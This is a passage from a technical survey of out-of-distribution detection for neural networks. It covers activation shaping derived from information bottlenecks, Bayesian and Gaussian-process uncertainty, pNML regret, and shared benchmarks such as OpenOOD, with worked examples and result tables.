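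| W | J, nats | I(Z; Z̃), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.31 |

J keeps rising toward 1 as W grows, so the best W for J alone is infinite. The information penalty keeps W finite. With β = 0 for simplicity, the loss is lowest at W = 1.73 when α is 0.5 and at W = 1 when α is 1. When α is 2 or more, the best W is zero and the activation disappears.

### Where clipping and pruning come from

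No such formula exists for shapes more general than a straight line, so Mondal and colleagues found the optimum numerically. They assumed Gaussian ID activations and tried three OOD distributions: a Gaussian with a different mean, a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, and a variant of the inverse Gaussian that puts most of its probability where ID activations are rare.

With a large α, the best function became flat for large activations in all three cases, which is the clipping that ReAct uses. The bottleneck penalizes every distinction that the reshaped activation preserves, so mapping all large values to roughly the same output avoids the penalty for distinguishing them. With a small α, the function instead sloped downward for large activations, like the shapes of the FS-OPT method.

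To test the connection, they added noise of increasing strength to ImageNet photographs and treated the noisy images as OOD. Stronger noise produced more spikes in the activations, and larger ones. The best shaping functions for noisier images kept less information, as expected if clipping works by suppressing spikes.

Pruning of small activations appeared with the Laplace and inverse Gaussian distributions. The likelihood ratio explains why. For their Laplace example, in which ID activations have a standard deviation of 0.66, the ratio of OOD to ID density is:

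| Activation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, OOD to ID | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 11 | about 1,260 |

Activations below 1 carry too little information about whether the input is OOD to justify distinguishing them. The optimal mapping sets them all to zero and preserves the differences among activations above 1.

Since the optimal shapes had similar parts, Mondal and colleagues proposed a piecewise-linear function (PLF) that can approximate all of them. It has three segments:

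- from zero to a first breakpoint, a line that can be flat at zero, which prunes small activations;
- from there to a second breakpoint, a rising line, which may start with a jump;
- beyond the second breakpoint, a line that can rise, stay flat or fall.

It has seven parameters. The 2026 extension, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, places the breakpoints at quantiles of the ID activations, so the same search ranges suit networks with different activation scales. Each column of the table gives FPR95 averaged over eight OOD datasets. ASH-S is a version of ASH with rescaling.

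| Shaping | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 74.0% | 31.7% |
| ReAct | 42.3% | 73.8% | 82.0% |
| ASH-S | 34.7% | 99.5% | 23.9% |
| PLF | 35.8% | 67.7% | 24.1% |

ReAct greatly improved detection on one network and greatly worsened it on another. ASH-S failed almost completely on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. PLF was always close to the best method, which is consistent with its being a family flexible enough to approximate ReAct, ASH-S, or neither.

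PLF needs no OOD data to train the network, but it needs some to set its parameters. For ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues tuned it on images of pure noise, which anyone can generate. For CIFAR, they tuned it on part of iSUN, a set of natural scenes that was also one of the eight test sets, and on ID images from the test split. The CIFAR figures are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

### How much the assumptions matter

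The derivation treats the activations as independent and reshapes each one separately. Suppose two activations each follow N(0, 1), with a correlation of 0.9 on ID inputs and none on OOD inputs. Each activation alone has the same distribution in both cases, so J is zero for each, and the theory gives no reason to preserve either. But J for the pair is 4.3 nats. A detector that used the covariance could exploit this difference, while separate shaping functions could preserve it only by accident.

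Independence may still be a tolerable approximation in some networks. Gomes and colleagues found that in most rows of the hidden features' covariance matrix, the diagonal entry was at least as large as the other entries combined. But they measured ID features, and the example depends on how correlations change on OOD inputs. Many weak correlations can also add up across thousands of features.

Making assumptions about the OOD distribution is riskier. If OOD activations are more concentrated than ID ones, say N(0, 0.25) against N(0, 1), the OOD-to-ID likelihood ratio is 2 at zero and 0.005 at an activation of 2. Weak activations then indicate an unfamiliar input, but pruning removes the differences among them. Such a case is plausible, since images of a single color often produce weak activations.

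The 2026 extension compares the assumed activation distributions with the real ones in four networks. In ResNet-50, activations resembled the positive half of a Gaussian for ID images and the positive half of a Laplace distribution for OOD images. In ViT-B-16, the ID and OOD activations resembled Gaussians of different widths. Both looked Laplacian in MobileNet-V2, and both had a large concentration at zero in ViT-L-16. PLF worked well on all four networks, but this only weakly supports the theory, because a function with seven tuned parameters can succeed even when the assumptions behind it fail.

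The theory also omits the score computed after shaping, as Mondal and colleagues acknowledge. Shaping can't add information about whether an input is in-distribution, so if both distributions were known, a likelihood ratio on the raw activations would do at least as well as any score on the shaped ones. ReAct improves detection because large activations wrongly push the energy score toward in-distribution. A full explanation would have to derive the shaping function and the score together.

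## Bayesian uncertainty about the model

The entropy of a single classifier's output is high for an ambiguous image but can also be low for an airplane that the classifier mistakes for a cat. To get a better signal, Bayesian methods consider many classifiers that fit the training data about equally well. These classifiers should agree on inputs like the training data because they were all trained to fit it, but training doesn't require them to agree on unfamiliar inputs. Their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right.

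### Splitting the entropy

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights w. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. For a given input, weights w give label probabilities p(y|w), and the prediction p̄(y) is the average of these probabilities over the posterior.

The entropy of p̄ is the total uncertainty about the label. It splits into two parts if, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes, someone who knew the weights would learn nothing more about the label from the training data:

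1. The total entropy is −Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y). Since p̄ is an average over weights, this equals the average of −Σ p(y|w) ln p̄(y).
2. Subtract the expected entropy of the individual models, which is the average of −Σ p(y|w) ln p(y|w).
3. The remainder is the average of Σ p(y|w) ln(p(y|w)/p̄(y)), which is the average KL divergence of a model's prediction from p̄.

This remainder is the mutual information between the label and the weights, so

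total entropy = expected entropy + I(y; w).

This is the same formula as for the mutual information between pictures and the clerk's notes, with models in place of pictures and predictions in place of notes. The expected entropy measures noise in the data, or aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information measures how much learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label.

The table applies the split to two equally plausible models and two classes, in nats:

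| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, models disagree | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Familiar and clear | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, both models misled | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information can separate the first two inputs, which entropy alone can't, but neither measure separates the last two. The last case is quite likely when the models share an architecture and a training set, because they may all learn the same features for telling cats from dogs and respond to those features in the same airplane.

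Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, found that ensembles of networks trained on two classes of points in a plane made confident predictions for OOD points far from all the training data. This happened because the ensembles' uncertainty depended on how close a point was to the boundary between the classes, and these points were far from it.

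### Doubts about the measure

Even when models disagree, mutual information may not measure the disagreement well. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites three criticisms by Wimmer and colleagues. Mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance, it doesn't always rise when predictions spread further apart around the same mean, and it changes when all predictions shift together.

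The first complaint depends on what ignorance means. If every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, the expected entropy is 0.5, and the mutual information is only 0.19. The mutual information rises to 0.69 if the only possibilities are two equally likely models that are certain of opposite answers. But someone who has narrowed the possibilities down to those two models arguably knows more than someone who finds every probability equally plausible.

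The third complaint, that mutual information depends on the probabilities themselves as well as the gap between them, matters more for detection. Two models that give "cat" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 1, the gap is the same but the mutual information is 0.075 nats. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) traces this to the curvature of entropy, which is the reciprocal of a class's average probability. Disagreement about a class with an average probability of 0.01 therefore gets 50 times the weight of equal disagreement about a class at 0.5. The paper uses an approximation based on this curvature to show which classes the models disagree about, which would help a user who cares mostly about a few dangerous ones.

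*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* instead uses the variance of each class's probability. This variance is 0.01 for both pairs of models. The paper also cites a finding by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the labels are noisy. That would be a serious problem for detectors, because real classes overlap.

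The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of model. As Gillis and Trappenberg stress, the same variability can count as aleatoric for one set of features and epistemic for another. For example, a color photograph might settle whether an animal in a grayscale image is a cat or a fox, but a network that receives only grayscale images has to treat that uncertainty as noise.

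### Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so practical methods sample from something simpler:

| Method | What it samples | Training | Cost of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Networks trained from different random starts | One full run per network | One pass per network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with random units switched off | One run | One pass per sample |
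| Laplace approximation | Weights from a Gaussian around the trained ones | One run, then a measurement of the loss's curvature | One pass per sample, or a formula |

A Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian over the weights that is narrow in directions where changing them would quickly raise the loss. The usual version applies this only to the last layer, so each input needs just one pass through the rest of the network.

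The samples differ in variety as well as in how much computation they require. Dropout and Laplace sample models near one solution, while the members of an ensemble can reach quite different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this variety for the strong uncertainty estimates of full ensembles. They also report that computationally intensive reference calculations of the posterior often differ substantially from the approximations that require little computation.

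Calculating mutual information requires a probability for each model, which an ensemble doesn't provide. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information makes sense only if the weights are random, and looks for a justification of ensembles that doesn't need a posterior. In practice, users weight the members equally, so the mutual information of a five-member ensemble can't exceed ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, even with a thousand classes.

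### Gaussian processes in one pass

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions. A kernel specifies the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, which typically decreases as the inputs get further apart. With the kernel exp(−d²/2) for inputs at distance d and one noise-free observation, the function's variance at distance d from the observation is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The model therefore becomes uncertain away from its data without the need to train several copies.

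Liu and colleagues motivate this behavior with a game in which nature picks the worst possible labels for unfamiliar inputs. The best prediction is then

P(ID) × the network's prediction + P(OOD) × equal probabilities for all classes,

where P(ID) and P(OOD) are the probabilities that the input is in-distribution or OOD. The result explains what to do with these probabilities but not how to find them, which is the detection problem again. Liu and colleagues take distance from the training data as the guide.

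Their method, SNGP, puts a Gaussian process on top of a network with the spectral normalization described earlier. An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with a row for every training input. SNGP instead passes the network's features through 1,024 random cosine functions and fits a Laplace approximation to the weights on these. If φ is the resulting vector for an input, the variance of a class output is φᵀΣφ, where

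Σ⁻¹ = identity + the sum of p(1 − p) φφᵀ over training inputs,

and p is the predicted probability of that class. Each training input reduces the variance in its own direction, and confident predictions reduce it less.

The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarizes what share of the flagged inputs are OOD as the detector catches more of the OOD inputs. Higher is better. Dropout used ten passes, and the ensemble had ten members.

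| Method | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 96.0% | 3.9 |
| Dropout | 0.971 | 0.832 | 96.0% | 27.1 |
| Ensemble | 0.964 | 0.888 | 96.6% | 38.1 |
| Gaussian process without spectral normalization | 0.976 | 0.887 | 95.9% | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 95.9% | 6.3 |

SNGP detected out-of-distribution inputs best and took about a sixth of the ensemble's running time, though the ensemble classified more accurately. Most of the gain over the single network came from the Gaussian process layer. But the table doesn't test mutual information, because Liu and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer metric instead, which depends on how large the class outputs are. They chose it because it worked better for distance-aware networks, so this may favor SNGP.

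SNGP also helped on text. In a network that sorts chatbot requests into 150 services, it raised the AUROC for detecting requests outside all of them from 0.897 to 0.969. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) also reports that SNGP and ensembles have complementary benefits.

### Inducing points as a codebook

DUE also puts a Gaussian process on a network's features, but it approximates the process with inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs that stands in for the training set. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) initialize the points by running k-means on the features. Training then moves them to reduce the KL divergence between the approximate process and the full one. Ten points were enough for CIFAR-10, and DUE ran only 3% slower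 than an ordinary classifier.

Inducing points are much like a codebook, and both methods choose their summaries by minimizing a KL divergence. But DAB's codes have to represent the encodings of inputs, while inducing points have to preserve what the training set implies about the function. Far from the data, the distance to a codebook keeps growing, while the variance of a Gaussian process levels off at its prior value. With the kernel above, inputs 3 and 30 units from all the data therefore have about the same variance.

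Feature collapse makes inducing points ineffective for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, just as it does a codebook. The training objective encourages collapse because its complexity penalty falls as the features of different inputs move closer together. To counter this, DUE uses the same constraints as SNGP and also applies spectral normalization to batch normalization layers, which rescale activations and which SNGP leaves unconstrained.

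With these constraints, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.958, compared with 0.876 for a similar model without them. The AUROC of a related Gaussian-process method rose from 0.498 to 0.959. However, the unconstrained models used VGG-19 and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet, so they differed in architecture as well as constraints.

### How far one input would move the posterior

Mutual information measures how much an input's label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. An alternative is to measure how much the input itself would reduce that uncertainty, which requires a model of inputs. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prefer this alternative because a classifier may discard evidence that an input is out-of-distribution if it doesn't need that evidence to predict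 labels.

They train a VAE but sample many versions of its decoder from an approximate posterior. For an input x, each of the M versions gets a weight equal to its share of the total likelihood:

w_m = p(x|θ_m) / Σ_j p(x|θ_j).

By Bayes' rule, the weights w_m would be the new probabilities of the model versions if x were added to the training data. The score is the effective sample size, 1/Σ w_m². It equals M, the number of versions, if adding x wouldn't change the posterior, and 1 if adding x would put all the probability on one version, so a low score means an unfamiliar input.

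If there are five versions of the model and their likelihoods are in the ratio 6:1:1:1:1, one weight is 0.6, the other four are 0.1 each, and the score is 2.5. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.38 nats. Multiplying every likelihood by the same amount changes neither number, so an image can't be classed as in-distribution merely because it is simple and has a short code under every version.

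The score is very sensitive to small differences in code length, though. Image code lengths often run to thousands of nats, and a code only 5 nats shorter makes one version 148 times as probable as another. If one of five versions has that advantage over the rest, the score falls to 1.05. The method works only if the versions' code lengths for familiar images differ by no more than a few nats.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also tried sampling the encoder, which helped when the OOD data looked very different from the training data but not when they were similar. The table gives AUROC:

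| Trained on | OOD images | Plain likelihood | Sampled decoders | Sampled encoders and decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight FashionMNIST classes | The other two classes | 0.565 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The second row is weak evidence for the method, because plain code length usually works on that pair and the baseline here was unusually poor. The first row is more encouraging, because plain code length fails on that pair in nearly every study.

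### Regret in place of a prior

Predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) needs no prior and no assumption about where the test input comes from. It measures how easily the model could have learned any label for that input:

1. Add the input to the training set with one of the possible labels.
2. Refit the model and record the probability it now gives to that label.
3. Repeat for every label and add up the recorded probabilities.

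The score, called the regret, is the logarithm of the sum. If the extra example never changes the model, the recorded probabilities are the ordinary prediction and add up to 1, so the regret is zero. If the model can fit either of two labels perfectly, the probabilities add up to 2 and the regret is 0.69 nats.

The regret is the extra code length needed to encode the true label, compared with a model fitted with knowledge of that label. Dividing each recorded probability by the sum of them all gives a prediction with the same regret for every label. Any other prediction must give some label a lower probability, which raises the regret for that label, so this prediction has the smallest worst-case regret.

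Refitting a deep network for each label would be far too slow. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore refit only the last layer, for which they derive a formula:

regret = ln Σ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢ^g (1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the original probability of label i. The number g lies between 0 and 1 and describes how much one new example could move the output. It is u/(1 + u), where u is a squared distance that, like the Mahalanobis distance, counts deviations more heavily in directions where the training features vary little. For two classes, the regret in nats is:

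| Original prediction | g = 0.1 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.034 | 0.158 | 0.264 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.006 | 0.079 | 0.322 |
| 99.9999%, 0.0001% | 0.000003 | 0.001 | 0.183 |

Regret rises with g in every row, which is desirable for detection. But a confidently misclassified airplane with g = 0.5 scores 0.001, well below an ambiguous cat with g = 0.1. Worst-case regret therefore shares the main weakness of mutual information, unless the input is so unusual that g is close to 1.

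Bibas and colleagues rescale all features to length one because OOD features tended to be shorter, which would lower their regret. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, using regret instead of the highest class probability raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.826 to 0.962. For a ResNet-34, the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.909. When the network had already been trained on outliers to give useful energy scores, regret made almost no difference on SVHN (0.964 against 0.965).

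They report improvements in nearly all of 74 tests, but none of the tests pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the usual hard case. They also didn't compare regret with the Mahalanobis distance on the same features. Since g is so similar to that distance, it's unclear how much the rest of the formula adds.

### When more data removes the uncertainty

In pNML, g shrinks as the training set grows, because one more example has less influence. The posterior of a Bayesian network narrows for a similar reason. Li and colleagues base their main objection on this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. With unlimited ID data, a model that classifies cats and dogs becomes certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty disappears, but it can still be given an image of an airplane. Epistemic uncertainty must therefore measure something other than whether an input is OOD.

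To illustrate this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation to the posterior over that layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network. They conclude that Bayesian methods and ensembles become worse detectors as ID data accumulate.

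The argument is right about the size of the uncertainty, but a detector needs only its order. Consider a last layer with two features, a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and p(1 − p) = 0.1 for every training input. The first feature has a typical size of 1 in training and the second a typical size of 0.1. By the formula for Σ, the variances of the class output are:

| Training inputs | Familiar input (1, 0) | Unfamiliar input (0, 1) | Ratio |
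|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 0.00010 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 10 million | 0.0000010 | 0.00010 | 100 |

As the posterior narrows, both variances vanish, but the unfamiliar input's stays higher, and its ratio to the other variance grows. In the limit, the variance becomes another distance score, ranking inputs by a distance scaled to the spread of the training features. Li and colleagues plotted the highest probability of the averaged prediction, which must approach that of a single network as the posterior narrows. Their plot doesn't test whether the variance alone would still rank inputs correctly.

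This reply works less well for mutual information. For two classes, mutual information is roughly ½ p(1 − p) v, where p is the predicted probability of one class and v is the variance of its logit across sampled networks, assumed small. An ambiguous familiar input with p = 0.5 and v = 0.01 then scores 25 times as high as an unfamiliar one with p = 0.999 and v = 0.1. Tiny variances are also hard to estimate from a few sampled networks.

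A stronger reply is that the posterior collapses everywhere only because the model has a fixed set of weights that the data can determine. A prior over functions can preserve uncertainty away from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared SNGP and DUE on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap, but with a million it was as confident there as near the data. DUE was about equally uncertain in the gap in both cases. SNGP uses a fixed number of cosine functions, so it has finitely many weights, while DUE keeps the flexibility of a full Gaussian process.

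This answers the claim that epistemic uncertainty must vanish, but what counts as unfamiliar then depends on the prior. DUE's kernel makes uncertainty grow with distance in feature space, and another kernel could rank the same inputs differently.

Real models are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their weights matches the truth, so certainty about the weights shouldn't count as certainty about the world. But misspecification doesn't widen the posterior. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, more data will fix the slope ever more precisely, and the line's extrapolations will have little uncertainty but still be wrong. Misspecification is therefore a reason to distrust a narrow posterior and to use a more flexible model.

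Ensembles may avoid the collapse in practice, since their members start from different random weights and can settle on different solutions even with plenty of data. In Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, an ensemble of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet clearly beat a single network on far OOD images, so disagreement between members was still useful after more than a million training images. Evidential networks, which are trained to estimate their own epistemic uncertainty in a single pass, were among the worst methods in that benchmark. There is little evidence on full ensembles of much larger models, where training even a second copy takes a lot of compute. Sharing most of the network and varying only the last layer takes less, but the members then share their features and can all fail to detect the same OOD input.

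## How the scores compare on the same tests

Nearly every result in the previous sections comes from researchers who tested their own method on networks and datasets they chose. Shared benchmarks test every detector on the same networks and datasets, but the rankings still change with the training set, the network and which shifts a detector is supposed to flag.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 covers about 40 methods and four training sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the near OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of objects. The far sets contain images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 photographs from 980 other classes.

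Zhang and colleagues found that no score was best on every test. ASH, which prunes and rescales activations, had the best AUROC in their main comparison on ImageNet's far sets, at 0.957, but on CIFAR-10's far sets its AUROC was 0.785, below the 0.907 of the highest class probability. Among scores for an ordinary classifier, the nearest-neighbor detector was best on CIFAR-10's near sets, at 0.906. On ImageNet, it did worse than the highest class probability on the near sets (0.711 against 0.760) and better on the far sets (0.902 against 0.852).

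The results also depend on the network. ASH and ReAct led on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but did much worse with two vision transformers. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, did much better with the transformers. The transformers classified images about five percentage points more accurately than the ResNet-50 but were not clearly better at detection.

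Training can matter more than the choice between two good scores. Training with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's AUROC on ImageNet's near sets from 0.782 to 0.822. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, and found that a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked on it.

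Many detectors also have settings to tune, and researchers used to tune them on the test images. OpenOOD provides separate OOD images for tuning. The CIFAR benchmarks use 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, and the ImageNet benchmark uses 1,763 from OpenImage-O. Their classes don't overlap with the test classes, but other images from the same collections serve as test sets. Tuning can therefore adapt a detector with many settings to the style of some test images, which can give it an advantage over detectors without settings.

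### Twenty-one detectors on two kinds of shift

In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal and colleagues compared their activation-shaping function, PLF, with the OpenOOD detectors that work on a finished classifier. On ImageNet this made 21 detectors. They tuned the detectors on new classes and then also tested them on eight covariate shifts. Three came from OpenOOD: corrupted images, changed styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The other five came from BROAD, a benchmark with two kinds of adversarial images, two kinds of generated images, and photographs that need several labels. The table gives average AUROC for seven of the detectors:

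| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet | Covariate shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | 0.914 | 0.806 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.712 |
| ASH | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.704 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.681 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.900 | 0.795 | 0.880 | 0.834 | 0.717 |
| Highest probability | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.680 |
| KL matching | 0.815 | 0.764 | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.676 |
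| Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.667 | 0.592 |

PLF was the only detector in the top three on every benchmark. The published averages for ImageNet-200 weight near and far sets differently for different detectors. The table weights all five test sets equally, which moves PLF from second place to first. But PLF's leads are small for a method with seven tuned settings. On ImageNet, its lead over ASH comes entirely from the far sets, since both scored 0.782 on the near ones. This comparison used only ResNets, so it doesn't test the sensitivity to architecture that Zhang and colleagues found.

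The order in the last column depends largely on one test, which uses pictures from BigGAN, an image generator. Most detectors rated these pictures as more familiar than real photographs, but temperature scaling scored 0.616 on them, compared with 0.414 for the unscaled probability. Without that test, ViM would lead with an average of 0.743, PLF would still be second at 0.737, and temperature scaling would drop to fifth.

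The benchmarks also differ in which images they count as OOD. OpenOOD has a second version, called full-spectrum, that counts corrupted and restyled images as ID. Mondal and colleagues count restyled images as OOD, so PLF's AUROC of 0.863 on them is a success in their test but would be a fault in the full-spectrum one. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images to the ID test set, the AUROC of the highest class probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on ImageNet's near sets, and most detectors lost more than 0.10.

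### Where the compression scores stand

Few compression-based scores appear in these comparisons. KL matching, the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbor distance do, and each stores all or a summary of the training set. PLF, which comes from an information bottleneck, appears in tests run by the people who proposed it. The comparisons don't include the learned bottlenecks and codebooks (VIB, CEB and DAB). The results for CEB and DAB come from the people who proposed them, and VIB has served mainly as a baseline in papers on its successors. The evidence for RDD, the compressor for sensor signals, and for Cluster Purging also comes only from their proposers.

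OpenOOD leaves out generative models because, according to Zhang and colleagues, these models had not yet worked at ImageNet scale and were generally worse at detection than classifiers. The reruns of density and diffusion scores in earlier sections partly fill this gap, but mostly on small images. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues compares DUQ and DDU on shared networks.

The families also require different things from a user. The pass counts in the Bayesian row of the table below follow Gillis and Trappenberg's classification, in which ensembles and dropout need several passes and some last-layer methods need one.

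| Family | Question answered | What must be stored | Passes per input | Works on a pretrained classifier? | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | Is the input improbable? | A density model | Usually one | Only if fitted to its features | Simple inputs with short codes |
| Difference of code lengths | Does a reference model describe it better? | Two models, or one and a compressor | One per model | Only if fitted to its features | Inputs unlike the reference model's |
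| Reconstruction error | How much does compression lose? | An autoencoder or diffusion model | One to thousands | No | Inputs that are easy to rebuild |
| Bottleneck rate | Is the encoding unusual? | An encoder and a marginal | One | No, the encoder needs training | Evidence that the encoder dropped |
| Distance to points | Are the features far from stored ones? | Class means, or all training features | One | Usually | Collapsed features, irrelevant directions |
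| DAB | Is the encoding far from a few Gaussians? | An encoder and a small codebook | One | No, the encoder trains with the codebook | Collapsed features, ambiguous ID inputs |
| Class outputs | Is the label uncertain or the pattern of outputs odd? | Nothing, or a template per class | One | Yes | Confident mistakes |
| Activation shaping | Do the class outputs stay high after reshaping? | A few settings | One | Yes | OOD activations unlike those assumed |
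| Bayesian uncertainty | Do plausible models disagree? | Several networks, or a distribution over weights | One to many | Some last-layer methods | Inputs that mislead every model |
| Outlier exposure | Does it resemble collected outliers? | Outliers, during training only | One | No, it needs further training | OOD inputs unlike the outliers |

### How much evidence a classifier keeps

A ranking shows which score did best but not how much better a score could do. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues estimated that limit by training a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate a network's ID features from its OOD features. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so they treat the oracle's error on held-out inputs as a lower bound on the error of any detector that uses the same features. On four ImageNet networks, even the oracle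 couldn't cleanly separate the hardest OOD sets from the ID data.

A small experiment shows how this happens. A network was trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on images of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because the network had never needed to tell the two apart, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

The floor is only approximate, though, because the oracle is linear. A nearest-neighbor detector can separate a ring of ID features from OOD features at its center, but the oracle can't.

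Irrelevant feature directions cause a second kind of error. Li and colleagues computed principal components from ID and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the choice doesn't transfer, since the 32 components that worked for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, made textures and wildlife photographs harder to detect. Li and colleagues' results are compatible with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that low-variance components contain much of the evidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi ordered components by the variance of ID data alone, and including OOD data moves the directions in which those data vary up the order.

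Scores based on class outputs had a different problem, which was that networks could be confident about OOD images and uncertain about ID ones. Averaged across 14 networks and three OOD sets, FPR95 was over 60% for the highest probability, the largest class output, entropy and energy. The networks often gave striped textures confident labels, for example. They were uncertain about ImageNet photographs that contain several known objects, and when Li and colleagues used only these as the ID images, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was around 0.6. In BROAD, photographs with several labels count as a shift to detect, so the same uncertainty improves a detector's results.

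Detection improves slowly with scale. Li and colleagues tested networks up to the largest DINOv2 model, and the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points short of perfect. The best of six ordinary scores did worse. Some apparent gains from pretraining occur because the networks have already trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. These networks showed a sudden jump in AUROC with hardly any change in accuracy.

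### Which of these limits apply to codebooks and bottlenecks

DAB and VIB train their own encoders, so the floor that Li and colleagues measured on ordinary classifiers may be higher or lower for them. One could check this for DAB by training an oracle on both the means and widths of its encodings. But missing features remain a problem, since a bottleneck trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is even less likely than an ordinary classifier to keep the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

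Irrelevant directions should cause fewer errors for DAB, because its representation has few dimensions. However, the labels determine which directions training keeps, and these may not include the ones needed to detect a given OOD input. A bottleneck can therefore reduce errors from irrelevant directions but add errors by discarding useful ones.

VIB's rate is less likely than class outputs to confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. DAB is more prone to this error when its codes correspond to classes. Autoencoders and diffusion models start from the whole input, so the oracle's floor doesn't apply to them, but their results depend on the choice of distortion measure.

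### Large pretrained models and other kinds of data

Most OOD photographs come from a different source than the ID ones, so a detector can succeed by detecting differences in style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using labeling errors in ImageNet itself. It selects 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that show something outside the thousand classes. For example, one image labeled "electric ray" shows a different fish, a Denison barb. In over half of the 655 images, the object is a close relative of the labeled class.

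They ran 21 detectors, including KL matching, on eight classifiers. The best of these combinations used a DINOv3 network with seven billion parameters and a relative Mahalanobis distance on features rescaled to length one, but still had an FPR95 of 64.4%. With a ResNet-50, the best detector had an FPR95 of 80.2%. The study also covered vision-language models, which match images to text, and no combination had an FPR95 below 51%.

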